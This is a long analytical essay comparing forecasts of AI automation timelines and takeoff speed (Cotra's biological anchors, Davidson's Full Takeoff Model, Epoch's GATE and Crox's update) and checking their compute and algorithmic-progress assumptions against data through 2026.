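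Potlogea and Ho tested the add-ons with a wedge of 10 and a planner who thought it equally likely that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. The wedge alone barely changed initial investment, but adding uncertainty about automation cut it from 24% of world product to about 15%. With all three add-ons, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* (2025) describes more than a fifth of output going to AI even under uncertainty, so the size of the cut evidently depends on the settings.

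This is a mild test because the most optimistic curve on the list is always the true one, so the planner's doubts can delay full automation but are never correct. The add-on also leaves out doubt about the training requirement, since every curve has the same slope and would reach 100% at the same compute if it kept rising.

The designers argue that they can leave out curves with other requirements because observations would soon rule them out. But observations can do this only after AI starts to automate new tasks. Before then, a curve that ends at 1e33 and one that ends at 1e41 are both flat at 10%, so a planner in 2025 couldn't tell them apart. The planner commits the first $25 trillion during this period. A planner who was unsure about the requirement might well start with a smaller investment, large enough to find out which curve was right.

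### Objections from economists

The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, calls GATE an impressive achievement and especially likes that it treats hardware and software separately. His main concern is the fixed value of ρ. AI that handles routine work makes experienced staff more valuable today, but it might later supervise or replace them. If the relationship between people and machines changes like this, a single number can't describe it throughout the transition, and he thinks many of the model's qualitative results might be fragile.

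Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the planner's path. GATE's wedge covers only the benefits of research that companies fail to capture. Companies also ignore some of the harm, such as the risk of political instability or of losing control of weapons. If the harm is large enough, the market could already be doing too much AI research, and slowing it might benefit society. The planner's $25 trillion figure does not reflect any of this.

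In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that housing, medical trials and politics could adjust in two years. Benzell pointed out that average output would have to rise that much across the whole world economy, including people who mine ore by hand.

They also questioned the automation curve, which Benzell found arbitrary. He thought the designers had modeled the supply of compute in more detail than they needed to, when the essential question was how compute turns into automated jobs. That criticism is fair, because the evidence is weakest on that question. The designers calibrated their assumption that computers had already automated 10% of tasks partly to the share of world output spent on computing, so Benzell was less fair when he said it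 came from nowhere.

Benzell also objected that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges complements driving a bus exactly as much as washing hair complements cutting it. Fradkin gave the example of their podcast's transcripts, which software now produces almost automatically. Without the software, the podcast would probably have no transcripts, so automating the task added little to output. Examples like this suggest that the share of tasks AI can do may overstate its effect on the economy, at least early on.

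Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and according to the documentation, GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. They defend the model by noting that critics attack it from both sides. Economists say it lacks robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers say it is too conservative because it rules out a rapid software-only takeoff. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

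Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either way about explosive growth. They find it hard to justify the confidence of sceptics in their own profession, and cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Much of this disagreement is about how much AI will be able to do, which GATE takes as an input. The paper notes that Davidson's model and one by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) also assume that more compute lets AI automate more complex tasks. The growth rates in these models depend on that assumption, so they give someone who rejects it little reason to change their mind.

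Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while allowing that investors may know something the model leaves out. Investors may also not know how much training compute full automation requires. If it requires 1e33, a few trillion dollars of chips might have been enough to automate the economy within years, but at 1e41 most of those chips would have worn out before they could contribute much to full automation. Investors who could not tell which figure was closer to the truth had good reason to spend far less than a planner who knew the requirement.

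## How uncertainty about the requirement passes into dates and takeoff speeds

If the training requirement is wrong, the forecast date is wrong too, by an amount that depends on how fast effective compute grows:

error in years = error in orders of magnitude / growth in orders of magnitude a year

Davidson estimates that human investment alone would add about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to the largest training run during takeoff. At that pace, a requirement that is three orders of magnitude too high makes the forecast six years too late (3 / 0.5). The medians of Cotra's lifetime and evolution hypotheses are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which is 26 years at the same pace.

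So a thousandfold error in the requirement matters less than it sounds, and Cotra's weighting of her hypotheses affects the central date even less. Astral Codex Ten points out that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely change her estimates. The others mostly widen the range of dates in both directions.

The growth rate can also be wrong. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run was about 11.5 orders of magnitude short of his requirement for AGI. Closing that gap takes 23 years at 0.5 orders a year, 16 years at 0.7 and 29 years at 0.4. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 in yearly growth can therefore shift the date as much as an error of three orders in the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the range of dates in Cotra's model was too narrow because it used single values for the improvement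 of hardware prices and algorithms. The model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

It also matters which tasks the error concerns. Ten years before full automation, in the median of Davidson's simulations, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years and FLOP per dollar every 3.1 years. Together they add about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, before any growth in spending. One year before full automation, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years, which adds about 2.5 orders a year. An extra order of magnitude would take five years at the early pace but only five months at the late one. Underestimating the compute for every task is therefore much more costly than underestimating it for the last few. (Five months is still too low for those last few, because a higher requirement at the top also means that AI does less of the research on the way there.)

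### The Monte Carlo analysis

To see how all the uncertainties combine, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. For most inputs, Davidson chose a best guess, a conservative value that makes takeoff slower, and an aggressive value that makes it faster. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw falls outside the two extremes.

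The training requirement is an exception. It comes from the biological anchors distribution, with the tenfold increase and the smaller tail beyond evolution.

Davidson correlated the inputs when he drew them. The strongest correlation is between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, because a world that spends heavily on software research probably spends heavily on chips too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide effective FLOP gap, since methods that use a lot of compute, such as long-horizon training, may be necessary only for the hardest tasks. A low requirement tends to come with fast growth in investment, which is easier from a small base. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme outcomes. The fixed limits on each input have the opposite effect.

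Some combinations of inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. If AGI takes 1e28 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 1e24 FLOP, but larger runs had already happened. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, Davidson redrew the other inputs but kept the training requirement. He kept it because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements to reflect that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, and lowering it again would count the same evidence twice.

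This is only partly convincing. Cotra's adjustment applied only to requirements up to 1e27 FLOP, or 1e28 after Davidson's tenfold increase. The lack of automation by 2023 is also evidence against somewhat higher requirements, because it rules out many of the gaps that might go with them.

This rough calculation assumes that half of the possible gaps between the 20% point and the full requirement are one to four orders of magnitude, and half are four to eight. On Davidson's curve, automation starts 1.5 times this gap below the full requirement. With a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, automation would start above 3e24 FLOP, the largest training run at the time, for about 96% of these gaps. The share falls to about 45% with a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and about 22% with 1e28.

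The standard update would discard the whole draw, including the requirement, whenever it contradicted the evidence. A requirement of 1e28 would then lose about three-quarters of its probability relative to 1e36. Davidson's procedure preserves that probability and narrows the gap instead. The problem is milder because he correlates the requirement with the gap, so low requirements already tend to come with narrow gaps. Even so, the simulations probably include too many very early dates and very fast takeoffs. The median date should be less affected, because most of the distribution lies well above 1e30.

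### Two distributions of dates

Davidson also ran the analysis with a lower distribution, whose median requirement is about 1e31 FLOP, for readers who found 1e36 too high.

| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 1e36 | Full automation, median requirement 1e31 | Takeoff in years, 1e36 | Takeoff in years, 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
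| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by 9.6 years, almost exactly what the rule predicts at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The tenth percentile moves by less than three years because it is already close to the present. The 80th percentile moves by 26 years because growth in spending slows once training runs take up a large share of the world's chips and output. Uncertainty that is symmetrical in orders of magnitude therefore produces a long tail of late dates.

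AI still could not automate every cognitive task in December 2026, so the earliest runs in both versions were wrong. They make up nearly a tenth of the runs that use the lower distribution.

The takeoff columns leave out runs that do not reach full automation by 2100. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, these are 11% of the runs with the higher distribution. Each column is ranked separately, so the date and the takeoff time in one row generally come from different runs. This is why the median takeoff can last only 2.9 years even though the median year for 20% automation, 2038.3, is five years before the median for full automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, another page on the model's website, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, probably from an earlier set of runs.

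With best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years. The median in the simulations is shorter, which Davidson attributes to two changes. First, the simulations redraw samples that combine a wide gap with a low requirement, since the two are incompatible. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. Second, the simulations allow for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further, to about three years.

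Takeoff within AI research is slower, with a median of 4.3 years, because research reaches 20% automation earlier than the rest of the economy but reaches 100% at about the same time. The lower requirement shortens the median only to 3.7 years.

### From 2053 to 2043

Davidson's median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for the biological anchors report. The difference is larger than the six years he finds with best-guess inputs, at least partly because the simulations let developers substitute runtime compute for training compute.

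The rest of the distribution shifts unevenly. Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 78% chance by 2100. In Davidson's simulations, the 10% point is only about a year earlier, but the probability reaches 80% by 2070 and 89% by 2100. Davidson gives less probability to requirements above the evolution anchor, which explains part of the increase by 2100, but at most six of the eleven percentage points. The rest must come from other parts of the model, such as AI that speeds up research and higher spending on training, which have the most time to take effect when the requirement is high.

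The same pattern appears when Davidson compares the two forecasts at three fixed requirements.

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Biological anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

(Davidson's table lists the last difference as 8 years, but his dates are 12 years apart.)

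In the biological anchors forecast, the dates for the lowest and highest compute requirements are 19 years apart. In Davidson's model, which includes feedback from automation, they are 12 years apart. Raising the lowest requirement by three orders of magnitude delays Cotra's date by seven years, and raising it by three more delays the date by another twelve. The second delay is longer because spending grows more slowly later in her forecast. In Davidson's model, each increase of three orders of magnitude adds six years.

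Feedback from automation saves more time when growth would otherwise be slow. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about nine years at 0.43 orders a year, the pace implied by Cotra's first two dates, and 16 years at 0.25, the pace implied by the last two. If automation makes progress 2.5 times as fast, it saves between five and six years at the faster pace and almost ten at the slower one.

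Part of the narrowing comes from Davidson's choice of gaps. From the top row to the bottom, the requirement for full automation rises by six orders of magnitude, but the requirement for 20% of tasks rises by only three, from 1e30 to 1e33 FLOP, so AI becomes useful relatively early even when AGI is very hard to train. If the gap were four orders of magnitude in every row, AI would need 1e35 FLOP to do 20% of tasks in the bottom row, and the dates would be further apart. Davidson says these comparisons are very sensitive to the gap.

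He also notes that his dates are for a harder target than Cotra's, so the shift would be larger if both forecasts used the same target.

The comparison raised his probability of AGI by 2060. Previously, a very high requirement was enough to push AGI past that date. In his model, delaying AGI that long probably takes both a high requirement and a narrow gap, so that AI offers little help until shortly before AGI arrives.

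### Why the requirement matters most for takeoff speed

A lower requirement makes takeoff shorter as well as earlier, because the gap is narrower and developers cross it faster. Davidson expects the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still raise its share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 afterwards. Without help from AI, crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude at the faster pace takes about three years, while crossing a gap of six at the slower pace takes 15, so takeoff is five times as long for a gap three times as wide.

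To find which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, then the penalty for dividing research among more people and the returns to software research. Smaller effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far runtime compute can replace training compute.

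An input can rank high in such a test because the model is sensitive to it or because its range is wide. Both are true of the requirement, so its rank partly reflects uncertainty about its value. Better evidence would narrow its range and lower its rank, even if the model stayed the same.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. A gap of seven orders of magnitude is possible if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP but impossible if it takes 1e28, so a test that keeps the requirement at 1e36 shows little about how much the gap matters in general. The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many settings of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and calculating how strongly each input correlates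 with the results across the 10,000 runs. The requirement would probably still rank near the top, given its range and its two effects on takeoff, but the order of the inputs below it might well change.

### One value at a time in GATE

GATE's default run uses one training requirement, so it produces a single path for investment and growth. *GATE* presents the model as a tool for exploring scenarios, and users have to enter a different requirement and rerun the model to see its effect. The requirement stays fixed even with the uncertainty add-on.

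Users can enter values spanning eight orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 16 years at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The actual spread of dates in GATE could be quite different, because the planner chooses how much to invest after seeing the requirement.

To turn several runs into a probability distribution, someone has to decide how likely each requirement is. The obvious source of those weights is the same report that supplied GATE's default.

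Davidson's results suggest that a single run using a central value for each input can give a reasonable central date but is likely to get the takeoff speed wrong, because speed depends on which values can occur together. His best-guess inputs give full automation in 2044, within a year of the Monte Carlo median, but a five-year takeoff, compared with a median of 2.9 years.

### Agreement between models that share the estimate

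Cotra's forecast, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE differ in many ways, but all three take their training requirement from the same set of guesses about brains and evolution. Similar results from them are therefore not independent confirmation. If those guesses are three orders of magnitude too high, all three models predict dates that are too late.

Some simple statistics make the point. Let s be the typical error that a group of n models share and o the typical error that each makes independently. The typical error of their average is

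√(s² + o²/n)

If models share an error of six years because they use the same requirement, and each has a separate error of four years, one model is typically off by 7.2 years and the average of three by 6.4. Averaging more models with the same requirement can't reduce the error below six years. If the models' errors were entirely independent, averaging three would reduce the error to 4.2 years.

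Agreement between the models is still informative about the parts that differ. If a model with fixed investment rules and one with an optimising planner both predict rapid growth at the same requirement, the result probably does not depend on how investors behave. Their agreement is not evidence that the requirement is right. The models also have other things in common. All of them measure progress in effective compute, Epoch AI wrote the code for both later ones, and Davidson took his rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

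Evidence from outside the biological anchors method would be a better check. In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson considers reversing the usual inference and using the gap to set a minimum for the training requirement. If AI needs 1e30 FLOP to do 20% of tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, AGI needs 1e38 FLOP, regardless of estimates based on the brain. This would base the estimate on AI's observed performance, but the evidence for such a wide gap is weak.

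He also mentions that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, which is a reason to doubt a takeoff of a few years. He replies that investment grew more slowly in those fields, that older methods improved more slowly than machine learning, and that AI was not speeding up its own research. These replies weaken the comparison considerably, but it has the advantage of not depending on Cotra's number.

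### What sampling leaves out

Drawing the training requirement from a distribution handles uncertainty about its size well. For example, the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many synapses. If both the parameter count and the running compute in Cotra's formula fell by a factor of 100, the training requirement would fall by a factor of 100^1.8, or about 4,000. That is 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about seven years at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the distribution already includes requirements that low.

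Other doubts are about whether a compute threshold is the right thing to estimate. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of compute can replace, the threshold does not exist. Widening the distribution cannot fix this, because each run still assumes that enough effective compute leads to AGI.

Both later models leave out data. Davidson says takeoff could be slower or faster than his model predicts, depending on how quickly developers can obtain better data and training environments. Rising investment and automation would help with data as they do with compute, but the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. He suggests a broader framework with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or better data. Such an analysis would need a forecast for data as well as for chips and algorithms.

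Progress might also come in jumps. In the model, AI's abilities improve smoothly as research accumulates, so a very fast takeoff happens only when the gap is narrow or growth is very rapid. Davidson gives a probability of about 6% to a jump, near the human range, equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is five orders of magnitude, which is more than his best guess for the gap.

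Delays in putting AI to use are harder to classify. Davidson leaves most of them out of the model but allows for them indirectly by choosing a narrower gap. The reviewer objects that a narrow gap and a long delay may shorten the measured takeoff by the same amount but lead to very different events. For instance, progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero.

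Davidson adjusted the simulated takeoff speeds by eye to account for these limitations. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of possible jumps. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because developers need time to gather data and deploy AI, and workers need time to move to new tasks.

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's adjusted estimate (years) |
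|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

His adjustments hardly change the median but make the range much wider. The 90th percentile is about 67 times the 10th after the adjustments, compared with about 16 times in the simulations. By his own judgement, then, the 10,000 runs considerably understate the uncertainty about takeoff speed. The adjusted figures exclude any deliberate effort to slow down because of catastrophic risks.

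The reviewer also wanted to test the model against events. One proposal was to start it in 2012 and compare its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress. That would be a weak test, since Davidson fitted some of the inputs to the same period, but the reviewer thought it better than none. Another proposal was to identify surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency is the easiest part to check, because researchers can measure both long before anyone knows how much compute AGI requires.

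## The inherited growth rates compared with data since 2020

A forecaster needs a growth rate for effective compute to turn a training requirement into a date. Davidson took his rate for algorithms from Cotra, who assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. Most data since 2020 point to much faster progress.

### Where the 2.5-year doubling came from

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the required computation halved roughly every 16 months. She also used a summary of a 2013 study of six other domains, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

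She then used her judgement to choose a slower rate. Researchers could directly improve a classifier's benchmark score, but not the performance of a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that there was "massive room for judgment" in this estimate and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast.

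A doubling every 2.5 years is growth of about 1.3 times a year, and a doubling every 16 months is about 1.7 times. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for 30% of the difference between 1.3 and 3, and the image-classifier data accounts for the other 70%. Her estimated growth rate would therefore have been too low even without the adjustment.

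Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses data from 231 language models instead. Those models grew larger as their algorithms improved, so Epoch had to separate the two effects statistically.

A more direct experiment gives a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

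However, their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, and some innovations, such as the transformer, help more at larger scales. Leading developers also have unpublished methods and data. Tripling every year is therefore plausible for the largest models, but much less certain than the growth in physical compute.

### Crox's update of the Full Takeoff Model

In 2025, John Crox made two changes to the interactive version of Davidson's model, using newer data. At its original settings, the model gives 2040 as the year of full automation.

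Crox's first change was to use Epoch's growth rates. Physical compute for the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 12 times a year. Crox estimated that it grew about 2.5 times a year in the original model. He kept Davidson's return of 1.25 on software research and made research inputs grow 2.4 times a year, which makes algorithms about three times as efficient each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). For physical compute, he sped up growth in the share of the world's chips used for AI training. He did not speed up growth in spending on chips, because the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much.

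The second was to lower the training requirement. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated that training them took about 1e27 effective FLOP, based on published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 and on prices, which he used as a guide to the size of the other two. In Davidson's model, as Crox reads it, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Going from 2.5% to 20% doubles the share of tasks three times, which takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Full automation therefore takes about 5.4 orders of magnitude more than 1e27 FLOP, which is close to the 2e32 that Crox uses.

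| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2e32 FLOP only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The changes save about five and eight years separately but only about eleven together, because a lower requirement saves less time when compute is growing faster.

Crox also calculated three scenarios in spreadsheets, mostly without the model's feedback loops. He added AI's help with research by hand once it became the main source of progress.

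| Scenario | AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Modest slowdown | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Serious slowdown | 2035 |

The mean is about 2030. He included the slowdowns because training runs could not keep growing at the same pace past about 2030 without data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. He also thought energy might limit a run to around 1e29 physical FLOP. For a run of that size to reach 2e32 effective FLOP, algorithms would have to be 2,000 times as efficient as those of 2022. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about seven years, and reaching 1e36 would take almost 15.

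### How much depends on the 2.5%

Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. He cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the AI evaluation organisation METR. The best models of late 2024 scored about as well on it as human researchers when both had around four hours. He also guesses that AI researchers would pay $500 a month for AI tools, which is about 1% of a $500,000 salary. Neither figure comes close to measuring the share of a researcher's work that AI could take over, since the benchmark tasks are short and self-contained, and people may value a tool that doesn't fully automate any task.

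The exact percentage has a modest effect. By the same calculation, the requirement is about 3e31 FLOP with a share of 10% and 1e33 FLOP with a share of 1%. The difference is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about a year and a half at Epoch's growth rate. A share of 0.25% would raise the requirement to about 1e34 FLOP.

Crox also treats a share of AI research as a share of the whole economy. At Davidson's ratio of 40% of research tasks to 20% of the economy, 2.5% of research corresponds to 1.25% of the economy. Using that figure would raise the requirement about threefold.

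Part of the drop from 1e36 to 2e32 also comes from a change of units. Crox and the interactive model both measure compute with 2022 algorithms, but Davidson's report states the 1e36 with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, 2e32 is equivalent to about 2e33 in the report's units, and the reduction is 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 3.7.

A more basic problem is that AI trained with 1e27 FLOP automates nothing on Davidson's original curve. Crox's calculation requires some automation to have started by 2024, and takes the rest of the curve from Davidson's guess about its width. The result no longer depends on Cotra's estimate of the brain, which is an advantage, but it depends more on the effective FLOP gap. Widening the gap by two orders of magnitude, as in the conservative scenario, raises the requirement from 1e33 to 1e35 FLOP.

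### Reconciling 3.6x, 10.7x and 12x

Alexander's February 2026 review uses Crox's work but gives slightly different numbers. He multiplies growth in physical compute of 3.6 times a year by growth in algorithmic efficiency of 3.0 times a year to get 10.7 times. Crox's figure of 12 times uses the same growth rate for algorithms but a higher one for compute. Epoch's compute figures were slightly inconsistent. Crox noted that the headline growth rate was 4.6 times a year, but that spending growth of 2.6 times and hardware improvement of 1.35 times multiply to only 3.5. Using 10.7 instead of 12 hardly affects the forecast, because both rates add just over one order of magnitude a year.

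Alexander also uses 3.6 for the yearly growth in *effective* compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. Crox gives 2.5 for the interactive model. The settings he lists multiply to about 2.3, but they leave out hardware improvements, which would raise the product to nearly 3. Whichever figure is right, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and it grew by about one.

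### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Alexander thinks so, and his numbers support him, at least on growth. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between the growth rates of 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which he says Cotra and Davidson ignored.

Alexander overstates the effect of Epoch's numbers when he says they move the date in Davidson's model to 2030. On their own they move it only to late 2034. The earlier date also requires Crox's lower requirement, which has the larger effect. A simple extrapolation supports Alexander better. The largest run in 2020 used about 1e23 FLOP, so at growth of 10.7 times a year, the largest run would reach 1e35 FLOP, roughly the median of Cotra's distribution, in 2032. But that assumes spending keeps growing at the same pace throughout.

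**Reasoning models.** A rival explanation is that AI developers improved their models in a new way, by using reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time these reasoning models appeared. Another measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers had not trained for.

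Alexander notices the change but doubts it was big enough to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. It may matter more than he thinks. Davidson thought extra thinking time could replace one to three orders of magnitude of training compute, but he left this out of his best-guess scenario. At the rate he expected, half an order of magnitude a year, that equals two to six years of growth.

In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph argues that the training compute requirement was never really tied to 2020. Cotra estimated that existing technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, though her final formula allowed for only one order of magnitude. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

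This objection is stronger now than it would have been at Cotra's slow rate of progress. Converting a requirement accurately from one year's algorithms to another's requires knowing which year it originally described. A ten-year error in dating the estimate changes the requirement by a factor of 16 if algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, and by a factor of about 60,000 if they triple in efficiency every year.

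One reader of Alexander's review suggested that social pressure might have led Cotra to adjust other inputs to keep a respectable date, even if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly. The reader noted that her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and that she attributed them mostly to thinking and conversation. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate of algorithmic progress because Hernandez and Brown had written almost the only relevant study in 2020.

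She had plenty of freedom in choosing the others, including the weights on the six hypotheses. But the suspicion is almost impossible to test, and it applies equally to later work. For example, Crox chose his 2.5% when short timelines were popular, and that figure produced a short timeline.

### Faster progress in 2026

Even Epoch's rates may now be too low, judging by new data from OpenAI. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, to help developers agree on common safety limits (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does so. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is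 (still) not plateauing*).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Multiplying the growth of effective compute by seven would be a mistake. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, some of the progress in the steep section was made during the flat years before it. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026, about twice the early rate. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed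 how it splits text into tokens, which may have affected the scores.

Loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that time came from later training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

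METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined capabilities directly and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

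The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public data well. METR also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up since then are redacted.

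### The largest training run and the 20% mark

We can now check the Full Takeoff Model against what AI does. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it takes 1e32 FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's chart gives dates but no training compute, so the size of the largest run has to be extrapolated. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced at the end of 2023, was trained with 5e25 FLOP. If training compute grew 3.6 to 4.6 times a year for the next three years, the largest run would use about 2e27 to 5e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. This may be too high if other developers also had trouble scaling.

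The conversion to 2020 algorithms adds much more uncertainty.

| Improvement in algorithms over six years | Factor | Largest run in late 2026 (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra and Davidson assumed | 5 | 1e28 to 3e28 |
| Patel and Han's small-scale total | 44 | 1e29 to 2e29 |
| Tripling every year | 729 | 2e30 to 4e30 |

If every leading developer progressed twice as fast as Epoch's trend in the last year, the figures in the bottom row would rise by about another order of magnitude, to between 2e31 and 4e31. All of these figures are below 1e32. On Davidson's curve, the first two rows imply no automation and the third implies automation of a few per cent.

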